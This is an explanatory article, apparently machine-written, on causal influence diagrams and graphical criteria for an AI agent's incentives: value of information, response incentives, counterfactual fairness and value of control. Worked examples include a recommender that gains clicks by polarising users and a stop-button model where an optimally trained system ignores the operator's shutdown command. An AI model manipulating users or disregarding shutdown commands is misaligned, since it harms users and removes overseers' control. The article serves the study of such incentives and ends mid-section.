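# Causal influence diagrams and causal definitions of agents and their incentives

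## Diagrams of decisions, causes and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the variables in the problem, including an agent's decision and the utility it seeks. Its arrows show which variables causally affect others, and which ones the agent can observe before it decides. An agent here is any system that selects actions to do well on some objective. It may be a person, but in most recent literature it is a machine learning model trained to maximise a score, such as the number of clicks on a website.

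One can often tell from the graph alone, without any numbers, that an agent which maximises its utility perfectly would not use a given piece of information, or would not gain by influencing a given variable. This matters to designers of AI systems who want to know before training whether an objective rewards unwanted behaviour, such as relying on an applicant's race or manipulating users. Later work also defines agents in causal terms. Under this definition, a system is an agent if its policy, the rule by which it acts, would change if its actions had different effects. Both lines of work combine the influence diagram, from decision analysis, with the structural causal model, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

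### Influence diagrams in decision analysis

According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value the information that the Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The usual tool was the decision tree, which branches at every choice and every uncertain event, but the Gulf problem had too many scenarios for a tree. A tree with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 end points. An influence diagram gives each variable a single node, so it can represent the same problem with ten nodes and the arrows between them.

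Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the idea into a general graphical language in the late 1970s. Their manuscript circulated as a 1981 technical report and first appeared in a journal as a reprint, which Horvitz (2005) introduced in *From the Guest Editor*. The language was meant partly to help people communicate. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, begin by complaining that mathematical formalisms communicate poorly with most people, who have no training in them, whereas a client and an analyst could discuss a diagram together. Computers could also process the diagrams. Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, supplied an algorithm that finds the best policy directly from the diagram, without first building a decision tree. Artificial intelligence researchers were slower to adopt influence diagrams. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and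 Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to the original proposal's lack of a formal underpinning, which left Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilistic dependence with no decisions in them) to become the focus of research.

An ordinary influence diagram has chance nodes for uncertain variables, decision nodes, and a utility node for what the decision-maker values. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the variable at its tail when deciding. An arrow into a chance node means only that the two variables may be probabilistically dependent, and a missing arrow represents a conditional independence. The arrows need not represent causation. According to *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first published in 1994), decision analysts had avoided causal notions for over a decade, largely because nobody had proposed a precise definition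 of causality. But a decision-maker needs some notion of cause to predict the effects of an action. For example, two people may agree that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but one believes that smoking causes cancer, while the other believes that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. They will disagree about whether taking up smoking increases a person's risk of cancer.

A decision analyst draws an influence diagram to help a client choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagram to predict what a machine learning system will do if training succeeds in making it optimise its objective. This requires asking what the system would do if something in its surroundings were different, so the arrows need a causal meaning. The paper grew partly out of an earlier preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*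 (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019). According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Ryan Carey then worked, the 2021 paper was one of the first publications of a working group that he and Tom Everitt founded in late 2020.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Formally, it is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables that the modeller describes (the endogenous variables). $\mathcal{E}$ contains one noise variable $\mathcal{E}^X$ for each $X$ in $V$, which accounts for everything the modeller leaves out. $F$ contains one function $f^X$ for each $X$, which computes $X$ from $\mathcal{E}^X$ and the direct causes of $X$, called its parents and written $\mathrm{Pa}^X$. $P$ is a probability distribution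 under which the noise variables are independent of each other. No variable may cause itself, directly or through others. All the randomness comes from the noise, so fixing the noise values $\varepsilon$ determines every variable.

A small recommender system can serve as an example. Its structure is that of an illustration in *Agent Incentives*, with invented numbers. The system shows a user one post $D$, which is either political or apolitical. The post affects the user's opinion $O$, which becomes polarised with probability 0.8 after a political post and 0.2 after an apolitical one. Post and opinion together affect whether the user clicks, $U = 1$ for a click and $U = 0$ for none, with these probabilities of a click:

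| | Opinion polarised | Opinion not polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.5 |

To turn the probabilities into functions, let $\varepsilon^O$ and $\varepsilon^U$ be independent whole numbers, each equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10. The opinion is polarised if $\varepsilon^O \le 8$ after a political post, or if $\varepsilon^O \le 2$ after an apolitical one. The user clicks if $\varepsilon^U$ is at most ten times the entry in the table. If the system always shows the political post, a user with $\varepsilon^O = 5$ and $\varepsilon^U = 7$ becomes polarised, since $5 \le 8$, and clicks, since $7 \le 9$.

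A hard intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The result is the submodel $\mathcal{M}_x$. Intervening differs from observing. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin to choose the post. Among users observed to be unpolarised, four in five have seen the apolitical post, because that post is more likely to leave them unpolarised, and their click probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. If an outside intervention instead makes all users unpolarised, half of them have seen each post, and the click probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40.

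A soft intervention is more general. It replaces $f^X$ with another function $g^X$ of the same inputs, and $g^X$ need not be constant. For example, a soft intervention could make users immune to posts, so that the opinion is polarised whenever $\varepsilon^O \le 5$, whatever the post. A political post then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 clicks on average.

The potential response $W_x(\varepsilon)$ is the value that a variable $W$ takes in the submodel $\mathcal{M}_x$ when the noise is $\varepsilon$. It describes what would have happened to the same individual under the intervention. For the user with $\varepsilon^O = 5$, the potential response of opinion is "polarised" to a political post and "not polarised" to an apolitical one.

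A nested counterfactual uses one potential response as the intervention for another. The expression $U_{O_d}$ denotes the clicks that would result if the user still saw the post that the system in fact shows, but held the opinion that a different post $d$ would have produced. Formally, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. Suppose $d$ is the apolitical post and the system in fact shows the political one. The user with $\varepsilon^O = 5$ and $\varepsilon^U = 7$ would be unpolarised, and an unpolarised user clicks on a political post only if $\varepsilon^U \le 3$, so this user would no longer click. The average over all users is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, compared with 0.78 when the opinion is the one that the political post produces. The intervention on the post affects clicks only through the opinion, and Everitt and colleagues later base their account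 of an agent's incentive to influence users on this construction.

The model needs functions and noise because probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened to an individual user who had seen the other post. Suppose that the apolitical post polarised users with $\varepsilon^O \ge 9$ instead of those with $\varepsilon^O \le 2$. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would stay the same. But under the original functions, 20% of users are polarised by either post, 20% by neither and 60% by the political post alone, whereas under the altered functions, 80% are polarised by the political post alone and 20% by the apolitical post alone. If each user sees a single post, no record of posts and opinions could distinguish the two models. Heckerman and Shachter make the same point with smoking and cancer. They move the uncertainty into a separate variable with four states, one for each way in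 which cancer could depend on smoking. This variable requires three independent probability judgments, more than the original cancer node needed. They call the result Howard canonical form. In general, a variable with $r$ possible values whose relevant parents have $q$ joint values needs $r^q$ such states, a number that quickly becomes large.

### Leaving the decision open

So far, the post has been either fixed or decided by a coin flip. A causal influence diagram lets an agent choose it. The diagram is a directed acyclic graph (its edges are arrows, and following them never leads back to the starting node) with chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes, and all its edges represent causal relationships. *Agent Incentives* calls the chance nodes "structure nodes" and defines utility nodes as having no children. The parents of a decision are its observations, and the edges from them into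 the decision are information links.

The recommender has a single decision with no observations, and the edges $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a fitness tracker whose diagram includes an information link. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve the user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity and receives only a step count. The diagram therefore has edges from activity to step count and to fitness, an edge from calorie intake to fitness, and one information link, from step count to calorie intake. The absence of an edge from activity to calorie intake represents the system's inability to observe activity.

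To calculate anything from such a diagram $\mathcal{G}$, we add noise variables $\mathcal{E}$ with a distribution $P$, as before, and a set $F$ that contains a function for every node except the decisions. Together these make up a structural causal influence model, written $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$. The utilities are real-valued. The agent's task is to supply the missing decision function. Everitt and colleagues concentrate on models with one decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning, for contextual bandits (where a system sees some context, picks an option and collects a reward), and for the choice of a whole policy in a longer task.

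A policy $\pi$ is such a function. It maps the observations $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ and a noise term $\mathcal{E}^D$ to a decision, and the noise term allows the agent to randomise. Once we add it to the others, every variable has a function again, and the result

$$\mathcal{M}_\pi = \langle \mathcal{E}, V, F \cup \{\pi\}, P \rangle$$

is an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals have their usual definitions. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, illustrate the same step with a garden. Rain and a sprinkler determine whether the grass is green, the weather fixes the probability of rain, and the agent picks the probability that the sprinkler runs given rain or no rain.

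An optimal policy is any policy that maximises expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. In the recommender the two candidates come out as follows:

- political post: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 expected clicks
- apolitical post: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 expected clicks

If the system shows the political post with probability $p$, the expected number of clicks is 0.48 + 0.30$p$, so the only optimal policy is to show the political post every time. "Optimal" here means only that the policy maximises expected utility in the model, where utility is whatever the designers chose to reward. Among unpolarised users, the apolitical post gets more clicks (0.5 against 0.3), but the political post does better overall because it tends to turn users into the kind who click on political posts.

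An intervention on $\mathcal{M}_\pi$ leaves the policy $\pi$ in place. If somebody depolarised all users, the recommender in $\mathcal{M}_\pi$ would keep showing political posts at 0.3 clicks each, although a different policy could now get 0.5. This is the right model for a system that is trained once and then frozen. Modelling a system that would learn of the change and choose its policy again requires another kind of variable, a mechanism variable, which represents the decision rule itself.

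### What follows from the graph alone

A diagram is useful because some conclusions follow from it whatever the numbers are. The basic tool for finding them is d-separation, which tests whether learning about one variable can give us information about another, given what we already know. Information can travel along paths in the graph with or against the arrows, and what we already know can block a path or open it.

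We can extend the fitness tracker example with an estimate of walking distance that software computes from the step count alone. Activity, step count and estimate then form a chain. We can learn something about activity from the estimate, but nothing more once we know the step count, which blocks the path. Activity is also a common cause of step count and fitness, which makes a fork, and knowing the activity blocks the path between its two effects. A common effect, or collider, blocks the path between its causes until we observe it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a visitor who starts to sneeze at a friend's house. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated until she sneezes. Scratches on the furniture then suggest a cat, which would explain the sneezing and make a cold less likely than it seemed when she first sneezed.

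In symbols, let $Z$ be the set of variables we know. A path is blocked by $Z$ if one of its endpoints is in $Z$, or if it contains

- a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$ with $W$ in $Z$, or
- a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$ where neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in $Z$.

The set $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if it blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$. Otherwise $X$ and $Y$ are d-connected given $Z$. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that d-separated variables are conditionally independent under every assignment of probabilities to the graph, while d-connected variables are dependent under at least one assignment, but not necessarily all.

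The same asymmetry applies to everything these diagrams show about incentives. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one structural causal influence model that fits the diagram has that incentive. If the diagram does not admit an incentive, no choice of functions and noise can produce it, but an incentive that the diagram admits may still be absent from a particular model. For example, the recommender's diagram admits an incentive to influence user opinion, and the incentive is present with the numbers above. It disappears if the click probabilities are changed to 0.9 for any political post and 0.5 for any apolitical one, whatever the user's opinion, even though the diagram is unchanged and the political post is still optimal. The graph also does not measure how strong an incentive is, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

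### Why every edge must be causal

d-separation is a matter of probabilities, and it works in an ordinary influence diagram as well as in a causal one. For most incentives this is not enough, since their definitions involve interventions. The question of how causal the edges have to be has a history of its own, because the term "causal influence diagram" is older than its present meaning.

Heckerman and Shachter introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for a weaker condition. They saw that an ordinary influence diagram can hide the effect of a decision. Suppose you bet on the toss of a fair coin and draw only two nodes, the bet and whether you win. The probability of winning is one half whichever side you back, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. But the bet matters, since on any given toss one bet wins and the other loses. Heckerman and Shachter therefore required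 that each variable stay the same whatever the decision-maker decides, as long as its parents are held at given values. In the coin example, this requires an arrow from the bet to the win.

The requirement constrains how decisions propagate through the graph but leaves much else undetermined. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare pairs of diagrams that satisfy it equally and have the same joint distribution under every policy. In one pair, the true diagram has an edge $X \to U$ that the alternative lacks. In a minimal case of this kind, $X$ copies the decision $D$ and $U$ copies $X$, while in the alternative $U$ copies $D$ directly. Observing the system under various policies reveals no difference, since all three variables always agree. But forcing $X$ to 0 makes utility 0 in the true diagram and leaves it unchanged in the alternative. Only the true diagram can explain why an agent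 would act in order to influence $X$.

Another pair of diagrams differs in the direction of one edge, which is $Y \to X$ in the true diagram and $X \to Y$ in the other. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin, $X$ copies it, and an agent observes $X$ and earns a point for guessing $X$ correctly. Intervening on $Y$ changes $X$ and therefore the guess. In the other diagram, the same intervention affects neither, so an analysis based on it omits the agent's response to $Y$.

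The same trick works on the recommender. We can draw clicks as a chance node $C$, with a utility node that copies it, and reverse the edge between opinion and clicks so that clicking affects opinion. With suitable probabilities, the joint distribution for each post is the same as in the original model. For example, after a political post, about 92% of users who click and 36% of those who do not are polarised. The reversed model also satisfies the weaker condition, because the post is a parent of both clicks and opinion, so holding the parents fixed also fixes the decision. If we intervene to depolarise every user, the click rate on the political post falls from 0.78 to 0.3 in the original model but stays at 0.78 in the reversed one. An auditor who relied on the reversed model would conclude that the system had nothing to gain from polarising its users.

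For this reason, Everitt and colleagues require every edge to be causal, both upstream and downstream of the decision. They credit Philip Dawid with proposing a hybrid of influence diagrams and structural functions in 2002, called a "functional influence diagram", and regard Howard canonical form as the most similar alternative. Howard canonical form supports counterfactual reasoning only about what lies downstream of a decision, so it cannot show how the decision itself would have changed. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, describes Dawid's own approach to causation as one that uses graphs, interventions and decision nodes but avoids counterfactuals.

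The stronger requirement is harder to meet, because the modeller cannot tell the diagrams in any of these pairs apart using only data on how a system behaves under different policies. The modeller must also know the direction of influence, either from experiments or from an understanding of the mechanism. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers of AI systems already have part of this knowledge, since they determine what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. This is convincing for the edges into the decision and into the utility, but it helps much less with an edge like the one from a post to a user's opinion, which the designers did not create.

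## What an agent would use: value of information and response incentives

A university trains a model to predict its applicants' grades and rewards it only for accuracy, but does not want it to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. Everitt and colleagues use this example to separate two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the model would predict better if it were given an applicant's race. The other is whether its prediction would change if the applicant's race were different. A model can respond to race even when being given that information would not improve its predictions.

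In the diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the university grade through the quality of its teaching. The model observes school and gender, but not race. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. Gender affects nothing except possibly the prediction.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every variable is 0 or 1, and each race and each gender is equally common. An applicant's school matches their race with probability 0.7, and their grade matches their school with probability 0.8. A correct prediction has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0, so expected utility equals accuracy.

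### Materiality and value of information

An observation is material if the agent could attain less utility without it. Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ be the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. Then $X$ is material if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

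The grade predictor does best by predicting a grade equal to the school, which is right with probability 0.8. Without the school, it can use only gender, and no rule based on gender is right more than half the time, so accuracy falls to 0.5. School is therefore material, but gender is not, since accuracy stays at 0.8 without it. Knowing that gender is immaterial makes the best policy easier to find. School and gender give four kinds of applicant, so there are 16 deterministic policies, but only four ignore gender, and one of those four is optimal.

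Value of information extends the idea to variables that the agent does not observe. We add a link from the variable to the decision and calculate how much the attainable utility rises. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives the example of a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. A player who sees the coin first always earns 1, while a player who doesn't see it earns 0.5 on average, so the observation is worth 0.5. The variable must not be a descendant of the decision, because the new link would then create a cycle.

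For a single decision-maker, value of information is never negative. Poh and Horvitz (2013) prove this in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, first published in 1996, by showing that choosing the best action for each value of the variable does at least as well on average as choosing the best single action. Decision analysts often express the value as the highest price worth paying for the observation. Poh and Horvitz point out that this price generally equals the gain in expected utility only for a risk-neutral agent, and *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) accepts a simple difference as an approximation. A machine learning system doesn't pay for observations, so the gain in its expected score is the natural measure.

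### Testing for usefulness on the graph

The graph alone can sometimes show that an observation is useless. Let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utility nodes that descend from the decision, which are the only ones the agent can affect. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

that is, if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from those utilities. Otherwise it is requisite. Gender is connected to accuracy only by the path from gender to prediction to accuracy, and the prediction, being the decision itself, blocks that path. Gender is nonrequisite. The path from school to grade to accuracy stays open, because the predictor does not observe the grade, so school is requisite.

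With one decision, a diagram admits value of information for a variable $X$ that does not descend from the decision if and only if $X$ is requisite once we add the link $X \to D$. The "only if" half is called soundness, meaning that if the criterion rules out value of information, no model that fits the diagram has it. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proposed the criterion in 1998, and they and later authors proved it sound. By d-separation, a nonrequisite $X$ gives an agent no further information about the utilities, given its decision and other observations. The expected utility of each possible decision is then the same whatever the value of $X$, so the agent can ignore $X$ without losing expected utility.

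The "if" half, completeness, means that no better test on the graph exists, because whenever $X$ is requisite, it has positive value in at least one model that fits the diagram. d-connection does not guarantee this. It only ensures that $X$ and utility are dependent in some model, and that dependence may not change the best decision. Suppose that two schools are equally large, and that 95% of students from one and 85% from the other get high grades. School is informative about grades, but the best prediction is still a high grade for every student, and accuracy is 0.9 whether or not the school is known.

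To close this gap, Everitt and colleagues show how to build, for any requisite observation, a model in which the agent needs it. The difficult case is an observation that is useful only in combination with another. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be two hidden coins, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent observes $W$, a copy of $S_0$, and $O$, the product $S_0 S_1$. It then chooses $D$ to be 1 or −1 and receives the utility $D \cdot S_1$. Neither observation is any use alone, since $W$ is unrelated to $S_1$, and $O$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever $S_1$ is. But

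$$W \cdot O = S_0^2 S_1 = S_1,$$

so an agent that sees both can earn 1 every time, whereas an agent without $W$ earns 0 on average. On the graph, $O$ is a collider between the two coins, and observing it opens the path from $W$ to the utility. A path with more colliders needs more coins, but the same multiplication recovers the last one.

An earlier attempt at completeness had failed. Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, first published in 1999, argued that existing methods did not correctly identify which past observations matter for a decision, and offered what they described as a complete algorithm. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's criterion tests whether $X$ is d-separated from the utilities given all of the agent's observations, including $X$ itself. But a path counts as blocked when one of its endpoints is among the known variables,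 so, taken literally, every observation would count as useless. In the grade predictor, that would include the school, which raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. Dropping $X$ from the known variables would not be enough, because unless we also add the decision, the path from gender through the prediction is open and gender wrongly counts as requisite.

Their proof had a separate gap, because it established only that utility depends on $X$. The example of the two schools with 95% and 85% high grades shows that this dependence alone is not enough. Everitt and colleagues say their own proof is, to their knowledge, the first correct one, and they note that two other groups found the result independently in 2020, after their preprint appeared. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the criterion to certain problems with several decisions.

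### From useful observations to responses

A material observation affects what an optimal agent does, and anything that affects the observation may do so too. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced response incentives to capture this, because value of information also covers things that the agent has no way to observe. A pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would still benefit from knowing the altitude, but cannot respond to it.

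A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, with the policy held fixed, some intervention $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$ changes the decision for at least one setting of the noise, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Unlike materiality and value of information, response incentives require a causal diagram.

To find out whether a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$:

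1. Test every observation and delete the information links from those that are nonrequisite. The remaining graph is the minimal reduction.
2. Look for a directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if there is one.

Links from observations that are not requisite can be deleted together without harming the agent. If an agent has two copies of the same report, each is redundant given the other, but the agent still needs one of them. d-separation keeps both links if the reports have a common hidden cause that also affects utility, because each report remains d-connected to utility through that cause even when the agent has the other, so both are requisite. More generally, any open path from the utility to a pair of observations must reach one of them first, and the part of the path up to that point makes that observation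 requisite. If neither is requisite, no such path exists, and the agent can do without both.

This reasoning also gives half of the proof. If we replace an optimal policy's nonrequisite inputs with fixed default values, d-separation guarantees that expected utility stays the same, so some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction contains no directed path from $X$ to the decision, an intervention on $X$ cannot change any input that this policy uses. The policy therefore does not respond to $X$, and one such optimal policy is enough to rule out a response incentive.

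The other half uses the same coins. Suppose a directed path leads from $X$ to a requisite observation $W$. Everitt and colleagues set $X$ to 1 and let $W$ equal $X \cdot S_0$, so that $W$ normally reveals the first coin. Setting $X$ to 0 makes $W$ equal to 0, so $W$ no longer reveals the coin. Decisions made in that condition can match the last coin only by chance and would earn 0 on average, while optimal decisions normally earn 1. The intervention must therefore change some decisions under every optimal policy.

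### The grade predictor with and without the school

In the grade predictor, the first step deletes the link from gender to the prediction. The path from race to school to prediction remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. The incentive is present with the numbers above, because the only optimal policy is to predict a grade equal to the school, and some applicants would attend a different school if their race were different. Yet race has no value of information, because the grade depends on race only through the school. A predictor given both race and school would still be right with probability 0.8.

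The number of applicants who would get a different prediction depends on the functions in the model. Let $\varepsilon^S$ be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and suppose that applicants of race 1 attend school 1 if $\varepsilon^S \le 7$, while those of race 0 attend it if $\varepsilon^S \le 3$. Then the 40% of applicants with $\varepsilon^S$ from 4 to 7 would have attended a different school if their race had been different. Now suppose instead that applicants attend the school matching their race if $\varepsilon^S \le 7$ and the other school otherwise. The probability of a match is still 0.7, but every applicant would have attended a different school if their race had been different. Data on race and school cannot distinguish these models. The data only show that at least 40% of applicants would have attended a different school, because the proportion attending school 1 is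 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the school from the model's inputs. No path then leads from race to the prediction, and the response incentive disappears. But race now has value of information. If the predictor could see race and predicted a matching grade, it would be right when school matches race and grade matches school, or when neither matches:

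$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

| The predictor observes | Best accuracy | Value of information of race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and gender | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| Gender only | 0.50 | 0.12 | No |
| Race and gender | 0.62 | 0.12 | Yes |

The change reduces the predictor to guessing, and it is also easily undone. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations with its inputs. Suppose the university replaces the school with a postcode that matches race with probability 0.9 and has no other connection to grades. Postcode then matches school with probability 0.66 and grade with probability 0.596. An optimal predictor would use it for this small advantage over guessing, and the response incentive on race would return.

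Poh and Horvitz show that the graph can sometimes rank variables by their value of information. If $X$ d-separates $Y$ from the utility, and neither descends from the decision, then $X$ is worth at least as much as $Y$ to an agent that starts with neither. Once the agent knows the school, race adds no information about grades, so school is worth at least as much as race. The graph implies this ranking but not the values themselves, which here are 0.30 for school and 0.12 for race.

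### Unfairness that accuracy rewards

A response to race is close to what Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual unfairness in 2017. For a policy $\pi$ to be counterfactually fair towards a sensitive attribute $A$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, and every combination of observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ that can occur with $a$. In words, changing a person's attribute must leave the distribution of decisions about them unchanged.

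To compute the left-hand side, Carey and colleagues first update the probabilities of the noise using what is known about the person, and then intervene on the attribute. For example, in the model where 40% of predictions would change, an applicant of race 1 from school 1 must have $\varepsilon^S$ between 1 and 7, with each value equally likely. Had the applicant been of race 0, they would have attended school 1 only with $\varepsilon^S \le 3$, which has probability 3/7. The optimal policy is counterfactually unfair because it predicts grade 1 for this applicant with certainty, but would have done so with probability of only about 0.43 if their race had been different.

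Everitt and colleagues prove that in any single-decision model, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute, such as race, if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A randomised policy can respond to the attribute and still be counterfactually fair, because an intervention may change individual decisions while leaving their overall distribution the same. To handle this case, they convert any fair optimal policy into a deterministic one that, in each situation, takes the first decision, in some fixed order, that the old policy might have taken. The new policy is still optimal and does not respond to the attribute.

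The theorem distinguishes unfairness that improves accuracy from unfairness that is merely possible. Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if the sensitive attribute is its ancestor. Both race and gender meet this condition in the original grade predictor, where the model observes gender directly and could use it. But using gender would not improve accuracy, so there is no response incentive on it. With the school removed, a model that predicted high grades for one gender and low grades for the other would be right half the time, which is as good as any other policy. An optimal model may therefore be unfair to one gender even though this does not make it more accurate. If there is no response incentive, a fair optimal policy exists, but training may not find it.

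Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example in which a model predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, address affects the number of recorded accidents, and marital status affects neither. Age affects the accident rate, but the model does not observe it. Unfairness towards age is impossible, unfairness towards marital status is possible but does not improve the predictions, and unfairness towards race may be necessary for the best predictions.

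Whether that last case should count as unfair is debatable. Carey and colleagues report the objection that counterfactual fairness rules out too much, since address may be a reasonable basis for predicting accidents. Carey describes a similar dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where female applicants were rejected more often because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. One response is path-specific fairness, which counts an attribute's effect as unfair only along particular paths, but somebody must then decide which paths those are. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues instead asked whether a model has an incentive to infer the sensitive attribute, using a criterion for what is now called value of information. Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that an incentive for unfairness requires both a response incentive and value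 of information for the attribute.

The grade predictor passes the combined test both with the school, where race has no value of information, and without it, where there is no response incentive. The version with the postcode fails, because the response incentive is present and seeing race directly would still raise accuracy from 0.596 to 0.62. This seems the right result, since the postcode is useful only as a proxy for race, while the school itself affects grades. But the test should be based on the graph rather than on the measured value of information. If the postcode matched race perfectly, seeing race as well would add nothing, so the measured value would fall to zero, although the graph would still allow race to have value of information. In a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues regard a formal understanding of such proxies as an important open question.

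### Responses that designers want

Some response incentives are desirable. A system should respond to a stop command, for example, but whether an optimal system will do so depends on its objective. Suppose an operator presses a stop button whenever continuing would cause damage, which happens in 10% of cases. The system's reward is 1 for continuing safely, −5 for continuing when this causes damage, and 0 for stopping. Always continuing gives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, whereas obeying the button gives 0.9, so every optimal policy obeys it.

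If we remove damage from the system's utility, so that it always earns 1 for continuing, the button no longer carries useful information. The link from button to decision is then nonrequisite, and the only optimal policy is to continue regardless. The link is also nonrequisite if the utility includes damage but the system can observe whether continuing would cause it. An optimal system may then ignore the button, including when the operator presses it for some other reason. So a designer can rely on a response incentive to make a system obey only if the command gives the system information that is relevant to its objective and that it cannot get otherwise.

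A response incentive also does not specify how a system will respond. The definition requires only that some intervention on the command changes the decision, so a system that worked faster when told to stop would satisfy it. Carey therefore uses a stricter condition, obedience, in his models of shutdown.

### What the graph cannot show

The grade predictor's diagram admits a response incentive on race, but whether the incentive is present depends on the model's parameters. If grades matched school with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the graph would be the same, but school would be useless for predicting grades and the response incentive would disappear. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. He suggests that the answer may resemble the known result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models.

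The graph also doesn't show the size of an incentive, which can mean either how much an agent gains by responding to a variable or how much its behavior changes when the variable does. The gain can be tiny even when the response is large. For example, if grades matched school with probability 0.51, observing the school would improve accuracy by only 0.01. The optimal policy would still be to predict a grade equal to the school, so a change of race would alter as many predictions as before. A real training process might miss such a small gain, and the trained model would then not show the response that every optimal policy shows.

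Measuring either quantity requires data about the particular system and its environment. Carey observes that with abundant experimental data, one might compute properties such as counterfactual fairness directly, without the graphical criteria.

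## What an agent would try to influence: value of control and instrumental control incentives

The recommender in the running example shows only political posts and so polarises 80% of its users. Polarisation may be how it gets clicks, or it may be a side effect of showing posts that people would click on anyway. A designer who wants to prevent polarisation needs to know which, and researchers have proposed several definitions to distinguish the two cases. The oldest concept, value of control, measures how much an agent would gain from controlling a variable, whether or not it is able to influence that variable.

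### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could attain more utility by also choosing the function that determines that variable. Formally, for a non-decision variable $X$ it is the gain

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ is the best expected utility without that control and $g^X$ ranges over the soft interventions on $X$. The gain cannot be negative, because the agent could always keep the old function.

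If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would do best to polarise every user and show them all the political post. This would get 0.9 clicks instead of 0.78, so control over opinion is worth 0.12 clicks.

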